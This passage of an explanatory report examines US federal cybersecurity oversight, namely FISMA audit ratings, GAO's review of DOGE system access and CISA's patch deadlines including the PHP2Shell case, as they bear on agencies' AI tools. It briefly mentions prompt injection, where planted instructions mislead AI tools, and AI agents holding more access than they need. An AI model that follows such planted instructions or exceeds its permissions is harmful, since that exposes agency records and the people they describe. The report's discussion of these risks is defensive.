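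### A good average can hide a weak function

Suppose an agency has the core scores below, all of them invented:

| Function | What auditors examine | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Oversight, risk strategy and suppliers' security | 4.0 |
| Identify | Inventories of systems, hardware and software; risk management | 2.4 |
| Protect | Settings, account access, data protection and training | 4.2 |
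| Detect | Continuous monitoring | 4.4 |
| Respond | Incident response | 4.6 |
| Recover | Contingency planning | 4.4 |
| **Average** | | **4.0** |

An IG who went by the average would rate this program effective. But its Identify score comes from 2s for its system inventory, software inventory and risk management, and 3s for its hardware inventory and automated view of risk. The agency has rules for listing its systems and software, but staff do not follow them consistently.

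This gap is serious for AI because an office could start using a rented AI tool that never reaches the central list. Security staff would then not know to monitor the tool or limit its permissions, even if they do both well for the systems they know about. The Protect and Detect scores would probably stay high after the audit, since auditors are unlikely to test an unlisted system. A careful IG could still use the weak Identify score to justify a "not effective" rating.

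OMB saw a version of this problem. It noted that agencies need sound governance and asset management before they can monitor their systems properly, and that the scoring had never taken this into account. In 2025 it therefore ran a trial calculation in the background that gave double weight to eight "foundational" questions, including those on inventories:

(2 × average of foundational answers + average of remaining core answers) ÷ 3

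If the invented agency averaged 2.5 on the foundational questions and 4.3 on the other core questions, its weighted score would be (2 × 2.5 + 4.3) ÷ 3 = 3.1, well below level 4. The trial did not affect the 2025 ratings, but OMB planned to use its lessons in 2026.

### AI is missing from the questions

OMB and the IGs' council also planned a comprehensive review of the questions for fiscal year 2026, but auditors seem to have kept using the old ones. An accounting firm used the 20 core and five supplemental questions from the April 2025 document in its August 2026 evaluation of a small federal body that oversees restoration of the Gulf Coast, according to Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026).

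None of the ten subject areas in that document is about AI, and none of the five supplemental questions mentions it. OMB tied the core questions to its policies on logging, software suppliers, detecting intruders on individual devices, and "zero trust," the principle that no user or device should be trusted just for being inside a network. M-25-21, the AI memo, is not on that list, although it has the same date as the final version of the questions, April 3, 2025.

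An IG can still examine AI under the ordinary questions. The question on system inventories covers cloud services and systems run by third parties, so an agency's inventory should include a vendor's chatbot, and an auditor could mark the agency down for omitting it. But nothing in the subject areas would prompt an auditor to ask whether hidden instructions can mislead an AI tool or whether an AI agent has more access than it needs, so two agencies at level 4 could differ widely on both.

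### The government-wide count

Inspectors general rated security not effective at 18 of 23 Cabinet departments and major independent agencies in 2021 and at 15 in 2022, according to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*. GAO reviewed the ratings and found that common causes of the poor results included weak accountability among managers and gaps in standards and quality control.

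Those figures are now several years old, and the newest count is not much newer. OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report* (2024) gives the number of large agencies with effective programs for five years:

| Fiscal year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large agencies rated effective | 5 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

No later annual report seems to be public, so the government-wide count ends before most of the recent growth in federal AI. People outside government can't use it to tell whether security kept pace with that growth.

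The inspectors general's council found that agencies' security programs had strengthened on average between 2020 and 2023, MeriTalk reported. The count of effective programs misses some of this progress, because an agency that improves from level 2 to level 3 is still rated "not effective."

OMB also scores agencies out of 100, and its results look much better than the IGs' ratings. In 2023 the average across 23 large agencies was 87, and 12 agencies scored above 90, up from one the year before. Nineteen scored 80 or more, including at least 11 whose own IGs did not consider their programs effective that year.

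OMB scores data that agencies submit themselves, such as how widely they have adopted encryption and multi-factor logins, while IGs independently check agencies' claims and ask whether managers apply their policies everywhere and measure the results. An agency can buy good security tools for most of its computers and still not know what is running on the rest. For AI tools that staff adopt on their own, the IGs' question seems more useful, but OMB's scores are better evidence that basic defenses were spreading.

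### What the incident figures show

Agencies reported 32,211 security incidents in fiscal year 2023, up 9.9 percent from 29,319 the year before. They attributed the increase mainly to better detection, more automation and training, and changes in how they track incidents. OMB cautioned that the data cannot show whether overall risk rose or fell.

About 99 percent of the incidents were at the bottom of the government's severity scale. Agencies reported none above medium priority and 31 at medium priority, up from one in 2022. They also determined that 11 incidents met the separate legal definition of a major incident.

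The largest category, with 12,261 incidents, or 38 percent, was "improper usage," which covers authorized users who break their agency's rules on acceptable use. Phishing and other email attacks came second, at 6,198, about twice the previous year's number. Agencies did not identify the method or could not fit it into a category in 5,687 cases, down from 11,144.

There is no incident category for AI. If an employee pasted benefit records into a banned chatbot and someone noticed, the incident would probably count as improper usage and be hard to distinguish from thousands of others. Commenting on that category, OMB concluded that agencies can detect when people break security policies, but that many lack automated ways to stop them. If that is still true, a written ban on unapproved chatbots will often depend on staff choosing to obey it.

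### Ratings since 2024

IGs have published many individual ratings since OMB's last count. The table lists six agencies with clear results, but they are not a representative sample.

| Agency | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Fiscal year 2024 | Level 4 |
| U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) | Fiscal year 2025, up to April 14 | Effective |
| Federal Reserve Board | 2025 | Level 3, down from 4; no longer effective |
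| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Fiscal year 2025 | Not effective, for the sixth year in a row |
| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Fiscal year 2026 | Not effective |
| CFPB | Fiscal years 2025 and 2026 | Level 2 in both years, down from 4 in 2024 |

Of these cases, HHS has the largest amount of sensitive information at stake because it runs Medicare and Medicaid. According to HHS OIG, the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined systems from five HHS divisions and found that none of the six functions reached level 4 on either the core or the supplemental questions. HHS has had the same result for six years, which suggests a lasting management problem.

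Agencies can earn a favorable rating, as the EPA did with a level 4 in EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025). The USAID result is harder to interpret. USAID OIG's *FISMA* concluded that the agency had run an effective program despite some concerns, but the evaluation stopped in mid-April 2025, while the administration was dismantling the agency. The evaluation therefore covers how USAID had been managing its security, but not what happened to its systems and data afterwards.

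The Federal Reserve Board's drop in rating, reported in Federal Reserve OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), came in the same year that OMB cut the number of questions and added the new ones on governance. The same IG also lowered the CFPB's rating that year. The change in questions could explain part of both declines, although the CFPB also had problems that would have lowered its score under either set of questions.

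Several weaknesses come up repeatedly in recent audits:

- **Slow repairs.** Six of seven IRS systems that auditors sampled had critical flaws that staff had not fixed within the required 30 days, as O'Bannon (2026) reported in *IRS Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2026, Says Report*. The IRS had made improvements in other areas, according to Bracken (2026), in *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says*.
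- **Old recommendations.** The firm that audited Veterans Affairs made 19 recommendations, only two of them new, according to Jamison (2026), in *VA FISMA Audit Flags Security Gaps, Issues 19 Recommendations*. The other 17 were therefore repeats.
- **Incomplete lists.** In 2025 the CFPB was still working on a software inventory that its IG had recommended in 2022.
- **Unsupported software.** The CFPB also kept using critical products whose makers no longer issue security updates.

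A November 2026 GAO review of zero trust found similar problems. GAO's *Information Security* lists 40 open recommendations from that review, spread across several departments. One calls on the Department of Agriculture to finish identifying the "actors" in its computer systems. The department, which could not list its AI tools, therefore also lacks a complete list of who and what uses its network. That list would presumably include AI tools that log in through service accounts.

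Some results are only partly public. The Justice Department's inspector general released only a commentary and summary of its FBI audit, for security reasons (DOJ OIG, 2026). The inspector general for the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, published some recommendations in July 2026, but *The DoW’s FY 2025 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (DoW OIG, 2026) includes a warning that its results do not fully represent the department's overall rating.

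Ratings also arrive late. Ernst & Young assessed HHS as of July 31, 2025, but the IG's report is from March 2026, and an office can adopt several AI tools in eight months.

### How the CFPB fell from level 4 to level 2

The CFPB's audits are unusually detailed about why a rating fell. The bureau handles consumer complaints and supervises financial companies, so its systems can contain Social Security numbers and confidential information about banks.

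At the start of 2025, about 65 people worked on the agency's security program, roughly 66 percent of them contractors. In February the government ended contracts for continuous monitoring, security control testing and program management, but kept the contractors who handled day-to-day cyber operations. By the end of the month, contractors made up about 25 percent of the remaining team, which would have been about 30 people if no employees had left by then. Employees also left, and the monitoring program did not operate for significant parts of the audit, which ran from April to October 2025.

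Auditors then found 35 systems without a valid authorization. Fourteen had expired authorizations, and the other 21 had never gone through the authorization process. For those 21, officials had instead signed memos accepting the risk, and the auditors objected that the memos were not based on any documented analysis. These findings are not evidence of a break-in, and the bureau reported no breaches of personal information the following year.

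The cuts don't fully explain the practice, since officials signed 19 of the 21 memos before February 2025, when the bureau still had its contractors. The IG rated the program level 4 in 2024 while the practice was going on, which suggests that a program can earn that rating despite a fairly basic gap in approvals.

The bureau agreed to all six of the auditors' recommendations, but management complained that the audit gave a "misleading impression" that security was lax. It said many of the systems were very low risk and held no bureau data. The auditors replied that the bureau's own list classed most of them as moderate risk, and that some held sensitive information. Management also wrote that the IG had never questioned the memos. The auditors said they had raised concerns in 2024 about the memo for one system, which the bureau uses to manage evidence.

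A year later the rating was still level 2, as Bracken (2026) reported in *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says*. The bureau had lost nearly 30 percent of its staff since September 2024, and the auditors wrote that this had hindered key activities. A single person now managed the data inventory. Ten of 14 earlier recommendations remained open. The bureau had submitted new evidence on nine of them after fieldwork ended, and the IG was still reviewing it.

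### Does a low rating mean weak security?

Christopher Chilbert, the CFPB's chief information officer, argued that the 2026 audit "lacks important context." He wrote that the bureau had reduced its vulnerabilities by 55 percent and shut down 46 systems, which strengthened its defenses but did not affect its FISMA score. He added that the bureau had no major security incidents in fiscal year 2026.

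Part of this argument is convincing. Shutting down a system removes a target for attackers, and a scale that mostly rewards consistent procedures may not reflect this. The figure for vulnerabilities is harder to assess without knowing how serious the remaining ones are. The lack of incidents is weaker evidence, because an agency with poor monitoring may fail to notice an intruder, and the bureau had lost much of its monitoring capacity the year before.

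It is also unclear whether the scoring rules are to blame. OMB tells IGs to focus on the practical effect of weak controls and to consider vulnerability scans, so the IG could have given credit for these improvements. Either the IG thought the improvements did not outweigh the problems, or the bureau's evidence came too late. The public version of the argument doesn't show which.

More broadly, agencies and IGs told GAO that some FISMA metrics were not useful, and GAO made two recommendations to OMB for improving them. OMB neither agreed nor disagreed, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity*. The IGs' complaint is notable because they do the scoring and gain nothing from making agencies look better.

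An agency with a low rating isn't necessarily about to suffer a breach, and the rating can miss real improvements. But the CFPB case also shows that the findings behind a rating are useful. "Level 2" alone wouldn't help anyone protect an AI tool, but a person deploying the tool can decide what to fix first if they know that the agency has stopped monitoring its systems or let their authorizations lapse.

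### When agencies withhold the records

Auditors can only assess what agencies show them, a limit GAO ran into when it reviewed the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort the Trump administration began in January 2025. DOGE placed small teams inside agencies, and GAO wanted to know which computer systems six of those teams could use and whether the agencies had applied their security rules to them.

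The review took 18 months, from March 2025 to September 2026. GAO established that the teams had access to more than 23 systems at four agencies, which used them for purposes such as personnel records, finances, contracts and grants. It could not determine how much access they had. Bracken described what each agency provided in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026):

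| Agency | What GAO learned | Why it did not learn more |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Levels of access to eight systems; some training records | Cited pending litigation or the nature of the information, and called the requests a burden |
| Education | Two of the six team members had access to its systems | Cited pending litigation or the nature of the information |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Two team members took privacy and security training | Cited pending litigation or the nature of the information |
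| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | The team had access to some systems | Disputed GAO's authority to do the audit |
| Small Business Administration | Nothing about access | Did not respond |
| Veterans Affairs | Nothing about access | Did not respond |

GAO rejected the agencies' reasons for withholding records. It has a legal right to the records and must keep them as confidential as the agency would, and it had routinely obtained similar information from these and other agencies for earlier cybersecurity audits. Two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Democratic lawmakers had requested the audit, and the oceanic agency's lawyer argued that a request from a committee's senior minority member was not enough to authorize it.

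GAO found that Congress and the public have no assurance that these six agencies protected the data. It did not find that DOGE staff had misused the data. GAO cannot tell whether an agency has excellent controls or none if the agency refuses to hand over its records.

GAO learned much more at the Treasury Department, where it could test specific safeguards. One DOGE employee had access to three federal payment systems in January and February 2025, according to GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026). GAO checked 14 security controls that should have applied to DOGE staff, and the Treasury bureau that runs the systems had implemented only five, MeriTalk reported. The results gave the bureau a list of things to fix.

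GAO compared the access that National Labor Relations Board staff had approved for the DOGE team with sign-in logs for the team's accounts, and reported no evidence that the team had used those accounts to enter the board's systems. That conclusion covers only April 16 to July 25, 2025, because GAO left the earlier period to the board's inspector general. GAO could make this check only because the board had kept the logs and was willing to share them.

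Logs like these would matter even more in an audit of an AI agent than in an audit of DOGE team members, whom GAO could at least ask to interview.

An agency that refuses to answer GAO can still face scrutiny from its inspector general (IG). Veterans Affairs did not answer GAO's questions about DOGE, but its IG published a review of the department's AI chat tools and a security audit within the same year. Each IG covers only one department, though, and GAO is best placed to compare access controls across many. In a separate GAO review of whether DOGE staff had completed ethics training and financial disclosures, information from ten agencies was late or missing.

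## Patch deadlines from 2019 to the three-day rule

Agencies either meet or miss a patch deadline, whereas their yearly ratings are broad judgments. Since 2015 the Department of Homeland Security, and later its agency CISA, has ordered civilian agencies to fix dangerous software flaws by set dates. The first order allowed 30 days for the most severe flaws, and the newest allows three days for the most urgent. The new deadlines become mandatory on December 7, 2026, so no agency has a compliance record under them yet.

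AI tools depend on patching because they run on ordinary software, such as web servers, operating systems and the code libraries that load the model. The deadlines do little about prompt injection because they cover flaws with a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the public register of software flaws. Some vendors have registered CVE numbers for specific prompt injection flaws in their products, but a language model's general tendency to follow planted instructions has neither a CVE number nor a patch.

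### Deadlines by severity

CISA issued BOD 19-02 on April 29, 2019. It covered only internet-accessible systems, which CISA scans regularly. Agencies had 15 days to fix a "critical" flaw and 30 days to fix a "high" one, counted from when a scan first detected it. The labels came from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10 and currently classes those scoring 9 or above as critical.

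That score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow, but not whether anyone is exploiting it. An agency could spend two weeks fixing a critical flaw that nobody was attacking while leaving alone a medium one that criminals used every day. BOD 19-02 also set no deadline for internal systems, where intruders do much of their work after breaking in.

### Deadlines by evidence of attack

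In November 2021 CISA added a second test with BOD 22-01, which created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a public list of flaws that attackers are already using. CISA lists a flaw if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear fix. Agencies then had to fix it on internal systems as well as public ones. The standard deadline was 14 days, or six months for older flaws, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners.

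Greig (2026) reported in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that CISA counts failed attempts as active exploitation. A KEV listing is therefore evidence that someone has tried to use a flaw, but not necessarily that anyone has succeeded.

The catalog helped agencies decide what to fix first, but a flaw that gave an attacker complete control of a public website had the same standard deadline as one that slightly weakened an isolated server. Agencies had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalize those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

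### How agencies did under the earlier rules

The clearest federal figures are old and come from GAO's 2020 report on binding directives, which looked at the 2015 order giving agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems. Over about four years, agencies fixed roughly 2,500 of 3,600 such flaws on time, or 69 percent. Compliance reached 87 percent in 2017 and later fell, which officials attributed to the 35-day government shutdown of 2018–19.

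This evidence is fairly good because the department checked the fixes with its own scans instead of relying on agencies' reports. It also gives reason to doubt that agencies can meet a three-day deadline. They missed about 30% of deadlines when they had ten times as long and had to fix only the most severe flaws on their most visible systems.

CISA's figures on the KEV catalog are more favorable. In September 2023 it said that civilian agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws since the catalog began, over 7 million of them that year, and that organizations fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than unlisted ones. The catalog seems to have changed what organizations fixed first. But the 12 million figure counts one flaw on 10,000 laptops as 10,000 instances, and it does not show how many instances needed fixing or how many were fixed on time.

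Audits of individual agencies, such as the IRS's 2026 evaluation, suggest that delays continue. But the IRS auditors sampled only seven systems, too few to estimate the rate of delays across the agency, let alone the government.

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of KEV-listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. CISA officials cited these figures when they explained the new directive, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The figures do not measure federal patching, because they cover organizations in general, most of which CISA cannot order to patch. Federal agencies may do better because they have had mandatory deadlines since 2015, but no recent public figure seems to show by how much.

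### Four questions and five outcomes

CISA replaced both orders with BOD 26-04 on June 10, 2026. Agencies now have to ask four yes-or-no questions about each flaw on each piece of hardware or software:

- **Is the asset publicly exposed?** The answer is yes if strangers can reach it over a public network such as the internet, wherever it physically sits.
- **Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?**
- **Can an attacker automate the attack?** This means automating every step from finding targets to breaking in.
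- **Does the attacker gain total control?** A flaw that reliably reveals login credentials counts as total control. One that only lets an attacker crash the software counts as partial.

CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every flaw with a CVE number. Agencies have to answer the first themselves, because only they know where they installed the software.

The four answers make 16 combinations. The windows below come from *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* by CERT/CC, a security center at Carnegie Mellon University. CISA based its table on a method for ranking flaws that CERT/CC maintains.

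| Automated attack? | Control gained | In KEV, public | In KEV, internal | Not in KEV, public | Not in KEV, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Total | 3 days + triage | 3 days + triage | 3 days | 60 days |
| Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Total | 3 days + triage | 14 days | 14 days | Next upgrade |
| No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days | Next upgrade |

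"Triage" is a forensic check for signs that someone has already broken in. "Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be a long way off.

Agencies have three days to patch any flaw with three or four "yes" answers, as Chris Butera, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, explained to reporters, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Tenable's guide misstates two of the rules. It puts every KEV-listed flaw that gives total control in the three-day group, but agencies have 14 days if the system isn't public and the attack can't be automated. Tenable also wrote that a flaw can wait for the next upgrade only when it meets none of the four criteria, but an unlisted flaw that gives total control of an internal system can also wait if attackers can't automate the attack.

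The days are calendar days, so a flaw that CISA lists on a Friday can be due on Monday. The clock starts when CISA adds the flaw to the catalog or when the agency records it on its monitoring dashboard, whichever comes first, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, which reproduces the directive's text. If an agency discovers an overlooked server a month after CISA listed the flaw, the fix is therefore already overdue. Overlooked AI tools are a real risk at a department such as Agriculture, whose inspectors could not confirm that its list of AI uses was complete.

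Agencies must also keep a running record of every system that outsiders can reach, tagged by owner, type and exposure, and confirm their public internet addresses to CISA every quarter. These lists may prove as useful as the deadlines, because a department reviewing its public addresses might find a chatbot that one of its offices put online without telling anyone.

### One flaw on a public chatbot and an internal server

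Suppose an agency runs the same model-serving software in two places. One copy powers a public chatbot that answers questions about benefits, and the other is on an internal server where staff use it to summarize case files. Researchers then announce a flaw in the software that lets attackers take total control and automate the whole attack.

At first, nobody is known to be using the flaw, and the agency has three days to fix the chatbot and 60 days to fix the internal server. On day 20, CISA sees attacks and adds the flaw to the KEV catalog. The internal server moves into the three-day group, and the agency has to check it for intruders. The directive is somewhat unclear about whether those three days run from the listing or from the day the agency first recorded the flaw. In the second case, the server would be overdue immediately. If the chatbot is still unpatched, it is well past its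 deadline and also needs the check.

The results change if the flaw only lets an attacker crash the software:

| Flaw | Public chatbot | Internal server |
|---|---|---|
| Total control, not in KEV | 3 days | 60 days |
| Total control, in KEV | 3 days + triage | 3 days + triage |
| Partial control, not in KEV | 14 days | 60 days |
| Partial control, in KEV | 3 days | 14 days |

If the software's maker is slow to release a patch, or if the patch breaks something, the agency can take the chatbot off the internet, which moves a flaw CISA hasn't listed into the 60-day group. This doesn't extend the deadline once CISA lists a flaw that gives total control through an automated attack, because the window is three days for internal systems too.

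One way the matrix fits AI tools imperfectly is that it judges exposure by whether outsiders can reach a system over a public network. The internal server in this example might open letters that members of the public have uploaded through another website. It would probably count as internal, although a stranger can get a file onto it. If the flaw were in the part of the software that opens files, the server could be nearly as easy to attack as the chatbot and still have a 60-day patch deadline.

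### What has to happen in three days

Patching a machine removes the flaw, but an attacker who got in beforehand may have stolen a password or installed a way back. This is why CISA added the forensic check for the most serious combinations. Its implementation guidance sets out a schedule, counted from the moment CISA adds a flaw to the catalog, as described in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, from the law firm Covington:

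| Time since listing | Recommended step |
|---|---|
| Within 2 hours | Decide whether the flaw needs triage, and if so call in the response team and set up a separate way to communicate |
| 2–24 hours | Save evidence that would vanish if a machine lost power, then apply critical patches |
| 6–24 hours | Start to isolate affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the intruder |
| 24–48 hours | Look for unauthorized access, stolen data and movement to other systems |
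| 48–72 hours | Write a report with a timeline, findings and next steps |

These steps are recommendations, and Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* notes that CISA intends to keep updating its guidance. But the steps show how much work an agency has to fit into three days. Their order matters because restarting a machine to install a patch can erase the evidence in its memory, so technicians have to wait for the investigators before patching.

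An AI tool with broad permissions makes the investigation harder. If an attacker took over a server whose service account could read every applicant's file, the team would have to work out which files the attacker opened, and it can do that only if the agency kept logs. An agency with few security staff may not finish this work in a weekend. The CFPB, for instance, lost its contractors for continuous monitoring in 2025. Butera said CISA could help agencies with this analysis, but CISA might struggle if a flaw in widely used software meant that dozens of them needed help at once.

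### Cloud suppliers

Agencies rent much of their AI from cloud companies, which do most of the patching. BOD 26-04 does not bind those companies directly. Agencies must work through FedRAMP for cloud services it has certified, and directly with the provider for others.

FedRAMP brought its own deadline forward to match. It had planned to make its new rules on flaws mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period to January 2028. Providers must now follow them from December 7, 2026. Providers that are not ready can keep their certification until March 7, 2027 under a corrective action plan, which every agency will be notified of. After that, FedRAMP will revoke their certification. FedRAMP said that most certified providers currently scan monthly, which is not enough to meet the directive.

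FedRAMP has more leverage over a cloud company than CISA has over an agency, because a company that loses its certification could lose government business. It is not yet clear whether FedRAMP would cut off a service that many agencies use every day.

FedRAMP is also stricter than CISA on one point, because its providers must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless the providers have evidence otherwise. In CISA's matrix, that assumption would eliminate the "next upgrade" window and cut the time allowed for an unlisted flaw that gives total control of a public system from 14 days to three. However, providers can often reduce the danger without fully fixing a flaw, for example by making it unreachable from the internet, and they can miss the KEV deadlines for "valid technical reasons."

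### A trial run with PHP

The best test so far of a deadline measured in days came in October 2026, before the new windows were mandatory. It involved two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language used by most of the world's websites. Either could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Researchers rated them 9.2 out of 10 for severity (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*).

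Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers made their first attempts at exploitation on October 17, four days before patches were available. Large numbers of attempts began soon after the patches came out. On October 21, CISA urged everyone to update immediately but said it had not observed any exploitation (gHale, 2026, *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*).

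For several days it was unclear how serious the threat was. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed by October 22, and Germany's cybersecurity agency considered the flaws harder to exploit than expected (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, posted claims of successful attacks and then retracted them.

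Good evidence of attacks came on October 24 from Adel Karimi, a security specialist at the AI company Perplexity, who runs decoy servers, known as honeypots, to attract attackers. Three of these servers recorded attackers running 35 commands through one of the two flaws (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*). The attackers tried to contact outside servers, but there was no sign that they downloaded malware. Karimi warned that his setup made the attack easier, so his results could not show how often it would work elsewhere.

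CISA added both flaws to the KEV catalog on the evening of Monday, October 26 and gave agencies until Thursday, October 29. It declined to answer Greig's questions about victims or the kind of exploitation it had seen. CISA could set this date before the matrix took effect because BOD 26-04 had directed agencies in June to start meeting any deadlines CISA set for listed flaws.

That Monday, Dream, an Israeli security company, said attackers had combined PHP2Shell with other steps to take full control of 25 servers, some with links to the US government. Constantin reported this as the company's claim. It is weak evidence that any federal agency was breached, because servers linked to the government may not belong to one, and Dream sells cyber defenses to governments.

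Little is known about what happened afterwards. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear on October 27. Alspach found no sign of the mass attacks people had feared. Jones (2026) noted in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that the security industry had come under scrutiny because the danger it warned of was slow to appear.

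No public report seems to show how many agencies met the October 29 deadline, and it was unclear how many federal systems used PHP. The research company Censys counted 42 million PHP services on the internet and found that owners had patched more than 10 million of them since October 21. Patching about a quarter in under a week is quick compared with Verizon's 43-day median, and the remaining services may not all have been vulnerable. CISA must report on agencies' progress to the secretary of homeland security, OMB and the national cyber director by the end of each fiscal year. A report covering October is therefore due by September 30, 2027, but CISA does not have to publish it.

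### Would a faster deadline have helped?

The table uses the PHP dates to roughly compare the three sets of rules. It assumes that an agency found the flaws on a public website on October 21, when the patches came out, and that CISA used each rule's standard window.

| Rule | Clock starts | Fix due |
|---|---|---|
| BOD 19-02: critical flaw on a public system | Detection, October 21 | November 5 |
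| BOD 22-01: flaw in the KEV catalog | Listing, October 26 | November 9 |
| BOD 26-04, if attackers can automate the attack | Detection, October 21 | October 24 |
| BOD 26-04, if they cannot | Listing, October 26 | October 29 |

Karimi recorded the first well-documented successful attack on October 24. An agency that met the earliest of these dates would have finished at about the time the attack began to work, while the older rules would have left the website open for another 12 to 16 days. The actual deadline, October 29, came five days after the attack Karimi recorded. In this case, BOD 26-04 was most valuable because it could have required an agency to act before anyone confirmed an attack.

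No deadline could have protected agencies from the attempts between October 17 and 21, because no patch was available. This is the strongest reason for the forensic check, though the check would have found little if those attempts failed.

An agency that took 14 days to patch would probably have been fine, since three-quarters of PHP services remained unpatched after most of a week and widespread break-ins had not followed by October 27. But officials had to choose a deadline without knowing this, and too long a deadline could have let attackers take control of many public websites.

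### The case for days

CISA's main argument is that AI shortens the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. A patch shows attackers which part of a program was faulty. Working out how to exploit the fault used to take an expert days or weeks, but AI tools can now do much of that work. Butera said that defenders "cannot afford to take weeks" with systems that attackers can exploit automatically.

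PHP2Shell supports part of this argument. Attempts to exploit it began almost at once, but even with much of the security world trying, outside experts took about four days after the patches to find working methods. A three-day window suits that pace, while a 14-day window is too long. But one unusually famous flaw cannot show how quickly attackers usually move, and it is unclear from the reports how much AI contributed.

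In October 2026, Nextgov/FCW reported that the FBI had removed an Accenture contractor after a missed security patch led to a breach.

### The case against hurrying

The first difficulty is the number of flaws. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), more than 100,000 had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, so an agency that rushed to fix every flaw would waste nearly all of its effort.

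By the same figures, the danger is growing. With the share of flaws that attackers use constant at 1.4 percent, twice as many flaws means about twice as many that attackers use, or roughly 1,400 in 2026. Nobody knows in advance which flaws those will be. CISA adds a flaw to the KEV list only after someone has tried to use it, so the other three questions are an attempt to predict earlier which flaws attackers will use.

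CISA addresses the volume problem by letting agencies put off most of the work, which it calls patching "smarter, not harder." It tested the matrix at one large agency, where 1 percent of flaws needed a fix within three days and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. AFCEA reported these as figures for federal agencies in general, but CyberScoop and Tenable both attribute them to a single agency. At that rate, an agency with 500,000 open instances would still have 5,000 to fix in three days, though a single update can often fix many at once.

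People who have run this kind of program disagree about whether agencies can keep up. Butera said they can, and that CISA would have chosen 24 hours if it had wanted a deadline they couldn't meet. Tod Beardsley, who once ran the KEV catalog at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, said he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could patch in three days today, and he expected three-day deadlines to be frequent. GAO's old figures support Beardsley's view, but agencies have since had years of practice with the catalog, and the new matrix lets them drop a lot of less urgent work. CISA has not yet published evidence that would settle the question.

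Fast patching can also break things, because an update may clash with other software and technicians with three days will test less than those with 30. In November 2026 the National Security Agency had an outage, one of several that month at large organizations. The director of national intelligence attributed it to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* There was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. BOD 26-04 doesn't apply to the NSA's national security systems, so the outage isn't evidence against CISA's deadlines in particular, but it is an example of the risk of hurried patching, even at a well-resourced agency.

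Taking a system offline avoids the risk of a faulty patch but interrupts service. Japanese banks and the websites of dozens of governments and businesses went offline during the PHP alarm, before anyone had confirmed a successful attack. The disruption is small for a chatbot that answers general questions, since people can phone instead. It is much greater for an AI tool that caseworkers rely on to process benefits.

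Testing patches matters particularly for AI tools because an update to the software that runs a model can change its speed or its answers. Agencies are supposed to test high-impact tools before using them, and with a three-day deadline, staff may have to choose between repeating those tests and patching on time. They could prepare by keeping a second copy of each important tool for testing patches, or by deciding in advance which tools they can switch off for a week.

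The riskiest part of BOD 26-04 may be its long patch windows. An unlisted flaw that gives an attacker total control of an internal server can wait for the next upgrade if CISA judges that attackers can't automate the attack. An attacker who got in through a phishing email could use such a flaw to reach an agency's AI systems and the records behind them. AI agents are also getting better at carrying out attacks that once needed a skilled person at each step, so CISA's judgment that an attack can't be automated may go out of date quickly. CISA has promised to review the windows every year and to consider shortening them. FedRAMP's rule that cloud providers should assume attackers can automate an attack looks safer, but an agency that copied it would lose much of the time the long windows were meant to free up.

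Some agencies will miss the deadlines simply because no patch exists. Greig reported that experts worry millions of websites still run very old versions of PHP that their owners probably cannot update, and many agencies depend on similarly outdated software.

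## Compliance with CISA's cloud security order

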